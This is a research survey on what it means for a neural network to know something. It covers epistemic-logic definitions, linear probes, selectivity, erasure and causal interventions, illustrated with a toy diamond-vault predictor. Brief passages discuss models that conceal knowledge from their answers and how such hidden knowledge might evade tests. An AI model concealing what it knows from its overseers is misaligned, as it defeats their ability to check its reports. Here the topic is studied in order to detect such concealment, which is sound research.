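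But the test fails on the sailing ship. Suppose the crew draws an accurate map, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it or sees a copy. Nobody's actions ever depend on the map, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated on board, even though a visitor would have seen an accurate map taking shape. One commenter, Pattern, saw no problem with this, since people who die with their information lose it. Flint answered that the ship can only lose knowledge it once had. For practical reasons, he would also want to know if his robot vacuum were building a model of human psychology, even if it never acted on the model.

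The two predictors show the same problem inside a network. Suppose both actuators fire, A computes D = 0 and T = 1, and someone then swaps the vault for one where only one actuator fired. A still correctly forecasts a diamond. Its forecast would be wrong only if neither actuator fired in the new vault and the pedestal is empty. The kidnapping test therefore shows that A knows what the camera will show, but not that A knows the diamond is gone. The same is true of B. A model that hides what it knows would pass the test in the same way, as long as the hidden knowledge made no difference to its behaviour.

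Charlie Steiner thought we count the sunken map as knowledge because we expect people nearby to be able to read maps. He thought that predicting this from the map's atoms alone would always give strange results in some cases, and that the prediction would need a model of who might read the map. Another commenter noticed that Flint's defence of the map applies equally to the recorder, since somebody could retrieve the hard drive and find accurate recordings on it, so either both contain knowledge or neither does. However, a driver would need much more computation to work out the shape of the track from the recordings than from a map. This seems right, and it weakens Flint's case for treating the ship as a counterexample and the recorder as a success.

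The same commenter sketched a definition of knowledge relative to an agent. A parchment contains knowledge of the coast for a helmsman to the extent that he can look at it, instead of at the coast, and still steer according to the coast. Ten thousand hours of video would give him less knowledge, because he would have to work through it before he could steer by it. The definition fails if the helmsman does not want to go near that coast, a problem the commenter left unresolved.

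In a comment, johnswentworth connects knowledge with action differently. An agent picks an action for every possible state of the world, but must pick the same action in any two states it cannot distinguish. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike. If someone gives him a piece of paper whose markings depend on the kind of iron, he can treat them differently. On this view, knowledge is the set of distinctions an agent can make, whether or not it uses them. This definition would cover the crew of the doomed ship, but it requires first identifying the agent and its options, which Flint wanted to avoid.

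### What Flint concluded

Flint ended the series unsure whether any of the four definitions was on the right track. He thought that mutual information between a region and its surroundings was necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, and that the version with digital layers might be necessary too. But a mathematical truth is the same in every run, so its entropy is zero and nothing has any mutual information with it. Mutual information therefore cannot be necessary for knowledge of mathematics, or measure what a model knows about it.

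In a follow-up essay, Flint considered some possible definitions of knowledge. If knowledge requires the ability to make predictions, a chemistry textbook contains none, because it cannot answer questions. If knowledge is a map plus a decoder, an ordinary rock might contain as much knowledge of chemistry as the textbook, since a superintelligence could derive chemistry from either. He was also reluctant to make knowledge relative to the reader, because he thought there must be an objective difference between a careful history of a battle and a book of carelessly invented stories about it. He rejected the idea that knowledge is a correspondence between map and territory, because such correspondences are everywhere. But he still believed there was something general to discover about how physical systems organise evidence into a form useful for planning.

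His literature review begins with a possible definition of knowledge from probability theory, in which an agent assigns probabilities to claims and updates them on evidence. Flint thinks this is helpful for designing a machine but much less so for interpreting one that already exists. He compares it to defining computation by the assembly instructions for one desktop computer. The review also covers the philosophical debate over whether knowledge is justified true belief, and the many attempts to repair that definition after counterexamples in which a justified belief is true only by luck. He relied mainly on one encyclopedia article for this, and found the debate disappointing because it concentrates on what people mean by "know" and "believe" and assumes there is a subject who has beliefs. He was more sympathetic to an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues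 from thermodynamics that nobody can form accurate beliefs without physical evidence.

Flint asked readers to point out what he had missed. He omitted the theory of interpreted systems, in which computer scientists attribute knowledge to a machine based on which possibilities its internal state rules out.

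## Knowledge as what an internal state rules out

People who design networks of processors often reason informally about what each processor knows. For example, they might say that once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, pointed out that such reasoning guided the design of protocols but was missing from the proofs that the protocols worked. They gave "know" an exact definition that applies to any machine with internal states, so one can also try it on a neural network.

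Halpern and Moses thought "knowledge" could have different meanings for different purposes. A processor might count as knowing a fact only if the fact appears in a designated part of its storage, or it might count as knowing anything it could deduce from the information available to it. Their main definition is closer to the second. It has to make a processor's knowledge depend only on what the processor started with and has observed since, and it has to allow a processor to know only true things.

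### Runs, points and local states

The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) sets out the standard version. At any moment, each component of a system is in a local state, which contains all the information the component has access to. A run is a complete history of how the components and their surroundings change. A point is a moment in a particular run. The system is the set of all possible runs. An interpreted system also specifies which basic facts are true at each point.

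A component i knows P at a point exactly when P is true at every point of the system where i has the same local state. In symbols, if sᵢ(r, t) is the local state of i in run r at time t, then

KᵢP is true at (r, t) if and only if P is true at every (r′, t′) with sᵢ(r′, t′) = sᵢ(r, t).

A component's local state rules out every point at which the component would have been in a different state. The component knows whatever is true at all the remaining points.

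Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with a sender that has to pass one bit to a receiver over a line that may lose any message but never alters one. The sender transmits the bit in every round until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver starts sending acknowledgements in the round after it gets the bit, and never stops. The receiver's local state is "nothing yet", 0 or 1. The sender's local state is its bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived.

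Suppose the bit is 1 and the line loses the first message. The receiver is still in the state "nothing yet", which it could also be in if the bit were 0, so it does not know the bit. The second message gets through and the receiver's state becomes 1. It can be in this state only if the sender's bit is 1, so now it knows the bit. The sender does not yet know that the receiver knows, because the sender's state would be the same if the line had lost both messages. When an acknowledgement arrives, the sender enters a state it can reach only if the receiver knows the bit, so the sender now knows that the receiver knows.

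The receiver never finds out whether its acknowledgement arrived, because its state is 1 either way. Even if it recorded the sender's silence, it could not tell whether the sender had stopped or the line had lost the sender's messages. If the sender acknowledged the acknowledgement, the sender would not know whether that message had arrived. The analysis also implies that the sender should stop only when it knows that the receiver knows the bit, because if it stops earlier, the receiver may never get the bit.

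None of this requires the receiver to store a sentence such as "the sender's bit is 1". Rosenschein's *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985) criticised the prevailing view that a machine knows a fact only if its state encodes the fact as a sentence in a formal language, or encodes other sentences from which the fact can be derived by logical rules. His alternative, the situated-automata approach, analyses knowledge through the relation between a machine's state and its surroundings. According to the entry *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* in a survey of agent designs, engineers also used the approach to build machines. They wrote a specification in a logic of knowledge and compiled it into a digital machine that met the specification but contained no symbolic expressions.

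This definition is attractive for neural networks, whose activations are not sentences either. We can show that a network in a given state knows the diamond is gone by showing that it is in that state only when the diamond is gone. We don't need to know how the network encodes that fact.

### The two predictors again

To apply the definition to the vault, we treat each layer of a predictor as a component and its activations as the local state. The system has four runs, one for each setting of the actuators a1 and a2, written 00, 01, 10 and 11 with a1 first. The table shows which runs share a state, and in which runs the state is enough to determine whether the diamond is there.

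| Local state | Runs that share a state | Runs in which it knows whether the diamond is there |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (a1, a2), in A or B | None | All four |
| D and T, in A | 01 and 10 | All four |
| The total inside B's unit | 01 and 10 | All four |
| The output C, in A or B | 01, 10 and 11 | Only 00 |

Both predictors always know whether the diamond is there if the local state is the inputs, since each pair of bits occurs in only one run. If the local state is B's output instead, B knows only when the camera shows an empty pedestal, because the camera can show a diamond whether or not one is there.

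These results agree with the mutual information between each state and the diamond, since a state carries the full 1 bit about the diamond exactly when it knows the answer in every run. But mutual information is an average over all runs, while this definition applies to each run separately. In the case that matters, where both actuators fire, B's total knows about the theft and B's output does not.

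So whether B knows depends on which of its numbers count as its state. Halpern and Moses leave this choice open on purpose. A processor's state could be its complete history, its current memory or just its position in the program, and they choose whichever suits the problem. They often use the complete history to prove that a task is impossible, because a processor that lacks the necessary knowledge even when it remembers everything cannot do the task. They proved in this way that two generals can never safely coordinate an attack if they communicate only through messengers who may get lost.

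By the same reasoning, if two possible runs give the predictor identical inputs but the diamond is gone in only one of them, no reporter that works from the predictor's internals can be right in both. A developer who found such a pair would know that the elicitation method was not to blame for the reporter's wrong answer.

The definition is much less informative when it counts a network as knowing something, because almost any difference between internal states is enough. A layer of a real network contains thousands of numbers, and two different inputs will seldom produce exactly the same ones. Suppose we change B's weights from 1 and 1 to 1 and 1.001. The totals in runs 10 and 01 become 1 and 1.001, and B's outputs stay the same. Under the definition, though, B's total now also knows which actuator fired. A developer could round the numbers before comparing them, but would then have to decide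 how much to round.

### Later layers cannot know more

Suppose a layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before. Two runs with the same activations in the earlier layer then also have the same activations in the later one, so the later layer rules out no run that the earlier layer leaves open. Any fact that is true in all the runs the later layer leaves open is therefore true in all the runs the earlier layer leaves open. This means the earlier layer knows everything the later layer knows.

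In the table, the inputs separate all four runs, A's middle layer separates them into three groups, and the output into only two. In a language model, the result applies to a whole layer, meaning its activations at every position in the text taken together. The activations at a single position can gain knowledge, because later layers bring in information from other positions.

Flint's objection to mutual information therefore applies to this definition too, because under it, processing old observations never adds knowledge. A network that recognises a thief in its twentieth layer already knew about the thief when it received the pixels, and a hard disk knows everything that follows from its recorded footage.

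### The set of possible runs

Whether an internal state counts as knowing the answer also depends on which runs are possible. Suppose the vault's software never fires both actuators at once, so run 11 is impossible. An output of 1 now occurs only when the diamond is there, and B's output counts as knowing the answer in every remaining run, although B's weights and activations have not changed.

Suppose instead that all four runs are possible, and that in some further runs a burglar comes through the roof without affecting either actuator. When one actuator fires, the inputs are the same whether or not the burglar has come. Neither predictor can ever know that the diamond is safe, even if the burglar comes only once in a million years, because the definition ignores how probable each run is.

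Fagin and colleagues say that the designer or the person analysing the system chooses the set of runs, and that describing a system well is more an art than a science. This choice is manageable for a communication protocol, because the protocol and the possible faults largely determine what can happen, but it is much harder for a trained network. If the runs are the training cases, and nobody tampered with the camera during training, the network counts as knowing that the diamond is safe whenever it predicts a picture of one. The first real theft is then outside the system, so the definition doesn't determine what the network knows in that case. If the runs include everything physically possible, the network knows almost nothing about the vault, because some unlikely sensor fault is nearly always compatible with its internal state.

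Facts that never vary cause a different difficulty. Halpern and Moses consider a processor that cannot tell any situation from another because its view is the same at every point. It still counts as knowing every fact that is true throughout the system. If Paris is the capital of France in every run, every component of every machine counts as knowing this, even a unit that always outputs zero. To avoid this result, the analyst would have to include runs in which France has another capital and the network has learned something different about France's capital.

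Someone also has to specify where the diamond is in each run. We can stipulate this in the invented vault, and software can record it in a simulation. In a real building, nobody can be sure where the diamond is, which is why the developer wanted to elicit the predictor's knowledge.

### Nothing false can be known

A component knows P if P is true at every point where the component has its current local state. The actual point is one of these, so whatever a component knows is true.

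This fits ordinary usage, but it makes the definition unsuitable for describing a network's mistakes. If the network learned from faulty records and its internal state represents the diamond as safe when it is gone, then under this definition the network doesn't know where the diamond is. A developer might well want the reporter to pass on the mistaken estimate, as Friedl and colleagues would under their definition of an honest answer.

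Halpern and Moses also describe a looser kind of interpretation, which assigns each processor a set of facts that it "believes". The set must depend only on the processor's history, and some of the facts may be false. However, this definition doesn't specify which facts to assign to a given network.

### Logical omniscience

The definition also implies logical omniscience, which means that a component knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Suppose a component knows P and knows that P implies Q. Then P and "if P then Q" are both true at every point where the component has its current local state. Q must therefore be true at all those points too, so by definition the component knows Q. The component also knows every logical truth, because a logical truth holds at every point of the system.

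For example, a computer that has received a large number n knows the prime factors of n, even if it has no program for factoring, because the factors are the same at every point where its memory contains n. By the same argument, B's inputs in the vault example know about the theft, although B never computes whether it happened. A component that does not know P also knows that it does not, because the same set of points is relevant wherever it has the same state.

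Choosing a different local state or set of runs would not help. Fagin and colleagues note that the result holds for any definition on which knowing something means it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, a later paper on agents with limited computing power, concludes that this approach suits only "ideal knowers".

Fagin and colleagues accept this because they treat knowledge as something an outside analyst ascribes, and do not assume that the components compute their knowledge or can answer questions based on it. This is reasonable for proving that a protocol works, but it is a serious defect in a definition meant for elicitation, where the purpose is to get answers. A reporter that couldn't name the factors of n would count as having failed to report something the computer knew. People disagree about whether a conclusion that a real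 network has not drawn should ever count as known, but few would want every logical consequence to count.

### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern proposed one repair for logical omniscience in 1988. They give an agent, along with its state, a set of sentences that it is "aware" of. The agent explicitly knows P only if P is in this set and is true at all the points the agent considers possible. It may therefore explicitly know P, and that P implies Q, without explicitly knowing Q, because Q may not be in the set. Halpern and Pucella compare this repair with three others in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*.

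For the vault, we could say that predictor A is aware of "someone has tampered with the camera" and predictor B is not. When both actuators fire, A would then know about the tampering and B wouldn't, which matches most people's intuition. But we got this result by choosing what to put in each predictor's awareness set. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* describes a general problem with awareness, which is how to determine which sentences an agent is aware of. For a network that contains no sentences, this is about as hard as the original question of what it knows.

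### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi's *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994) starts from agents that have to act on what they know. Such an agent must be able to compute its knowledge, which the original definition does not require. For example, a protocol designer might say that A stops sending a message once it knows that B has received it. A may be able to work this out before B acknowledges the message, for instance from a third processor's message that only makes sense if B has received A's. In practice A doesn't look for such clues and keeps sending until the acknowledgement arrives. The designer uses "knows" to mean that a particular test has succeeded.

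The definition of algorithmic knowledge brings in computation by splitting an agent's local state into data and an algorithm. Given a sentence and the data, the algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?". "Yes" means that the agent knows the sentence, "No" that it doesn't, and "?" that the algorithm cannot determine whether it does. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of P if its algorithm answers "Yes" to P.

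The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state. Suppose one algorithm always answers "Yes" and another always answers "No". On any question, one of them is right about whether the agent knows. Being able to run either wouldn't give the agent knowledge, because it would also need to know which one to use. The same is true of readings of a network's activations. The rule "a total of 2 means tampering" is correct for predictor B, but B doesn't use it.

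Encryption shows the difference. Two people receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the key. The content follows from the encrypted text, so both of them know it under the original definition. Only the person with the key can recover it efficiently, so only that person has algorithmic knowledge of it. Similarly, two blackjack players may see the same cards, but the expert uses a better algorithm and so knows more about whether to draw another.

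Algorithmic knowledge avoids logical omniscience but gives up most of the structure of the original definition. An agent whose algorithm answers "Yes" to everything would "know" every sentence, including false ones, so Halpern and colleagues say that the notion is really one of belief. For knowledge, they require the algorithm to be sound, meaning it answers "Yes" only when the agent knows P in the original sense, and "No" only when it does not. An algorithm that always answers "?" is sound but useless. If a sound algorithm always answers "Yes" or "No", algorithmic knowledge coincides with the original kind, and the agent is again logically omniscient.

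Halpern and Pucella show that, for any finite list of sentences, one can construct an awareness model or an algorithmic one in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. These repairs therefore impose no general laws of knowledge beyond those of propositional logic. Requiring the agent to consider at least one genuine possibility restores some laws in awareness models, but it makes no difference to algorithmic knowledge, which depends only on the algorithm's answers. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* instead restores structure by requiring the algorithm to derive its answers from a fixed set of deduction rules, which may be simple enough to run quickly.

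The main obstacle in using algorithmic knowledge for elicitation is finding the algorithm. If we treat a network's weights as its algorithm and its activations as its data, as is natural, then the vault predictor's algorithm forecasts a picture and does not answer questions about the diamond. If we treat the reporter as the algorithm, then the system knows whatever the reporter says "Yes" to, and elicitation succeeds automatically. A language model does answer questions, so we could say that it knows whatever it answers "Yes" to when asked. This would avoid the original definition's problem of including far too much, but it would leave out the latent knowledge that the model's answers conceal.

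### Applications to AI systems

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the original definition to systems of several AI agents. The global state is the state of the whole system, and an agent's observation consists of the values on its input wires after filtering. The agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every global state that would give the agent the same observation. A designer can work out from the wiring alone which facts each agent could know and which facts a group could know together. An agent's abilities do not affect what it knows under this definition, so a weak model and a strong one in the same position know the same things. The definition is useful for checking whether an agent has access to the information it needs, but it does not describe what happens inside the agent's network.

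*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) maps each state of a neural network to a set of interpretations, where an interpretation is one way of making the sentences of a logical language true or false. The states that the network finally settles into give its beliefs. As with Halpern and Moses, a state corresponds to the possibilities it leaves open, but here someone has chosen the mapping from states to possibilities, and the network's beliefs can be false. Researchers can supply the mapping themselves for a network they built to encode a known set of logical rules, but they would first have to find it for a predictor that came out of ordinary training.

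## Knowledge as information that can be decoded and is used

One way to map a network's states to facts is to train a probe on labelled examples. Much of the research on probes assumes, at least implicitly, that a model knows a fact if a probe can recover it from the model's activations (the fact is decodable) and if this information causally affects the model's outputs (the fact is used). The first condition is meant to include facts that the model's answers conceal, and the second is meant to exclude mere traces, such as the marks that light leaves on a rock.

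### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They run the model on a few thousand statements whose truth they know and record the activations at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)). For example, if the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −3, activations of 3 and 1 give a total of 2, which the probe converts to a probability of 0.88 that the statement is true. The probe's penalty is about 0.13 if the statement is true and about 2.1 if it is false. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the average penalty and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

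The researchers then score the probe on new statements and need a baseline to interpret the score. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. One probe labelled each word by whether it was part of a name and, if so, what kind. It was right for 93.5% of words, but always choosing the most common label would have been right for 86.1%.

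Linear probes are popular partly because of the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a network's representations. If this is true, a weighted sum of activations is enough to read a concept. A simple probe also has less capacity to compute the answer itself.

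### When the probe does the work

In the vault, the diamond stays in place (D = 1) when exactly one actuator fires. Suppose a linear probe on the inputs a1 and a2 outputs "in place" when w1·a1 + w2·a2 + b is above zero. To be right in all four cases, it needs w1 + b and w2 + b to be above zero, and b and w1 + w2 + b to be zero or below. But each pair adds up to w1 + w2 + 2b, which would have to be above zero for the first pair and zero or below for the second. This is impossible, so the best score a linear probe can get is 3 out of 4.

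A nonlinear probe with two internal units can get all four right. One unit detects whether at least one actuator fired, the other detects whether both did, and the probe subtracts the second output from the first. The table gives the best possible scores at each place in the two predictors.

| Activations | Linear probe for D | Nonlinear probe for D | Linear probe for T (tampering) |
|---|---|---|---|
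| Inputs a1 and a2, in A or B | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| D and T, in A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The total inside B's unit | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The output C, in A or B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The nonlinear probe succeeds on predictor B as well as on A because the probe itself works out where the diamond is. Allowing only linear probes distinguishes A from B for the diamond's location but not for the tampering, because a linear probe can detect tampering from the raw inputs by checking whether a1 + a2 is above 1.5.

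Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, which vary with the sentence the word is in. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn those labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

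| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two larger probes are almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the nonlinear one is nearly as accurate on nonsense labels, which it can only memorise, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

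Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internals of AI systems, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. However, the measure depends on choosing a suitable control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model of Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but has only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the paper pointed the other way. The paper's explanation is that control tasks assume the representations contain nothing about the random labels, and so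 attribute all accuracy on those labels to the probe.

A good control targets the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

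Even a selective probe may detect information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet probes recovered the tense of new sentences about as well from these networks as from ones trained on mixed tenses. In one design, the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Much of the information came from the word representations that the networks started with. When one simple network started from random word representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%.

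### The MechELK definition

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, define latent knowledge in terms of decoding. Take a question with several candidate answers, and let h(y) be the activations at some layer after the model has read the question followed by answer y. The model has latent knowledge of the correct answer y* if, for some layer and some linear functional φ (a weighted sum of the activations),

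φ(h(y*)) > φ(h(y)) for every other candidate y,

while the model's ordinary answer is not y*.

But the functional may be different for every question. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a model reads "What is the capital of France?" three times, each time followed by a different answer.

| Answer | Activations | φ = first activation | φ = second activation | φ = minus their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
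| Paris | 1, 2 | 1 | **2** | −3 |
| Lyon | 3, 1 | **3** | 1 | −4 |
| Rome | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Each answer ranks first under one of the functionals. If the model ordinarily answers "Lyon", then by this definition it has latent knowledge that the capital of France is Paris, but other, equally good functionals rank Lyon or Rome first.

This almost always happens when a layer has many activations. With two candidates, we can subtract the other candidate's activations from the favoured one's and use the difference as the weights. The favoured candidate's score then exceeds the other's by the squared length of that difference, which is positive whenever the activations differ. With k candidates, we can require the favoured one to beat each rival by exactly 1. This gives k − 1 linear equations, with one unknown weight per activation. They have a solution whenever the differences between the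 favoured candidate's activations and its rivals' are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Park and colleagues' example has 4 candidates and 4,096 activations, which gives three equations and 4,096 unknowns.

This argument holds whichever candidate is correct, so the definition implies that a model has latent knowledge of the right answer to nearly every question it gets wrong. It implies the same of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

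To avoid this, the definition needs one layer and one functional for all questions. That is still not enough when there are few questions because, by the same reasoning, a single functional on 4,096 activations can usually fit any pattern of answers, even a random one, to up to 4,096 two-choice questions. The functional therefore has to be fixed using some questions and then pick the right answers to new ones, which is how researchers ordinarily score a probe.

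Park and colleagues do not add this requirement. Their method finds the features of the activations that differ most between the correct answer and the wrong ones, keeps those that make the correct answer more probable when strengthened, and combines them into a direction for that question. To check that the directions agree across rephrasings of a question, they compare directions within 50 sets of five paraphrases and report an average cosine similarity of 0.89 (where 1 means identical directions). This makes it less likely that a direction depends on a question's exact wording, but a direction built to favour "Rome" might be just as stable.

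The step that strengthens features does test whether they affect the output. Without this step, the method's false positive rate on one set of questions rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. But this step also starts from the correct answer, and there is no comparison that starts from a wrong answer. Park and colleagues also offer a proof that any feature that passes the test establishes latent knowledge. They reason that if strengthening a feature slightly raises the right answer's probability, strengthening it enough will make that answer the most probable. That doesn't follow, since the probability might rise from 1% to 3% and then fall.

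The reported accuracy of the method is 84.7%, against 78.5% for a probe based on consistency between contrasting statements. This result is hard to interpret because the method's inputs include the correct answer, so getting it back is weak evidence that the model knew it. A developer also could not use the method to find out whether the diamond is still there, because they would have to supply the answer first.

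### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing information about it. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final word-prediction step and compared its accuracy with the original. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions, since removing any directions might lower accuracy.

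| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
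| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Before any erasure, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy because it could see them. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions, so BERT's final step evidently uses that information. Phrase boundaries were as easy to decode as some of the other properties, but erasing them did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm as erasing the relations. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09, though six is a small sample.

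Whether a model uses a piece of information also depends on the task and the layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than the random control did. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them in the last one.

Erasure can also remove too much. A probe for tampering in predictor B reads the total in B's only unit, so erasing the probe's direction deletes the total. With the total fixed at 0, B always forecasts an empty pedestal and is right in one case out of four, which looks like proof that B uses information about tampering. Elazar and colleagues check for this problem with a second control, in which they give the erased property back to the model and retrain its final step. If B got back only T, it could be right in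 at most three of the four cases, which would reveal that the erasure had also removed something else.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another and observes the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) used it on small networks trained to continue strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task, but erasing depth caused no loss of accuracy there. Blocking the network's attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions) from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with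 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

The researchers used patching, which replaces activations from a corrupted string with those from an intact one, to identify the second layer's attention step as critical. Patching before that step recovered nothing, and patching after it recovered everything. However, other interventions showed that the depth and distance directions help to compute where the network attends. Erasing information without changing the final answer therefore doesn't show that the network never uses that information.

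Causal abstraction compares a network with a small causal model of how the relevant variables interact. Geiger, Potts and Icard applied the idea to neural networks in 2021. For the vault, the causal model is "C = D or T". We decide which part of the network carries each variable, replace one variable's value with its value from another run, and check whether the output changes as the causal model predicts. Predictor A passes this test. For example, if we copy T from the run with no actuators firing into the run with both firing, D and T are both 0, and A forecasts an empty pedestal.

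Predictor B fails if each variable must be a weighted sum of activations, because its single total cannot carry two variables separately. If we allow any code, however, B passes every swap. A total of 0 can stand for neither diamond nor tampering, 1 for a diamond, 2 for tampering, and 3, which never occurs, for both. B outputs 1 for every total except 0, as "D or T" requires. Removing the tampering while the diamond stays missing changes the total from 2 to 0, which changes B's forecast. Changing the total from 2 to 1 also removes the tampering, but it puts the diamond back, so the forecast stays the same. Whether B uses the tampering therefore depends on the code we allow and on what we replace the tampering with. A probe that is too powerful raises the same problem, and limiting the decoder is one response to both.

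### What the recent experiments add

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists.

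Removing features on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that matched only the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Part of the gap arises because the researchers chose the shared features for their effect on the output. When they chose features using half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

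In one test, removing the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and did not make the model more accurate. So these features do influence the answer, but removing them biased the model towards "False" and did not reveal the truth. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a similarly surprising result in a small language model that chose the wrong one of two names more often than chance. The model's activations contained decodable information that a name had already appeared, which looked like the cause of the error. Removing that information lowered accuracy from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%.

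*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) contains some of the most direct evidence about which information a large model uses. For each word in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues computed the direction in the activations that, on average over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They called the set of activations made up of a few of these directions the J-space. It lets them read which words the model is disposed to say and swap one word for another inside the model.

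In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They could read the word "spider" from the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with that for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions. This is stronger evidence than erasing a representation and finding that the model performs worse, because the answer changed as it should if the representation meant "spider".

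They also split ordinary representations of such intermediate ideas into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of trials, against 28% for the much larger remainder. When they prevented the remainder from influencing the J-space, swapping the remainder worked on only 6% of trials. Training a probe to recover a concept does not favor the part that the model relies on for these answers.

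Another experiment used Spanish passages that never named the language. The word "Spanish" could be decoded from the model about equally well whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a switch into another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed the language it named, and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed a sentence in French. Across eight passages, the swap nearly always affected naming the language or author and hardly ever affected the other two tasks.

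So the same decodable information can be used in one task and not in another, and the model must have used some other representation of the language to write Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues also found computations whose intermediate results were missing from the J-space. For example, the model could break lines at the right width without any readable character count there. When they asked the model for the count, it appeared in the J-space, and swapping it changed the answer from 46 to 65.

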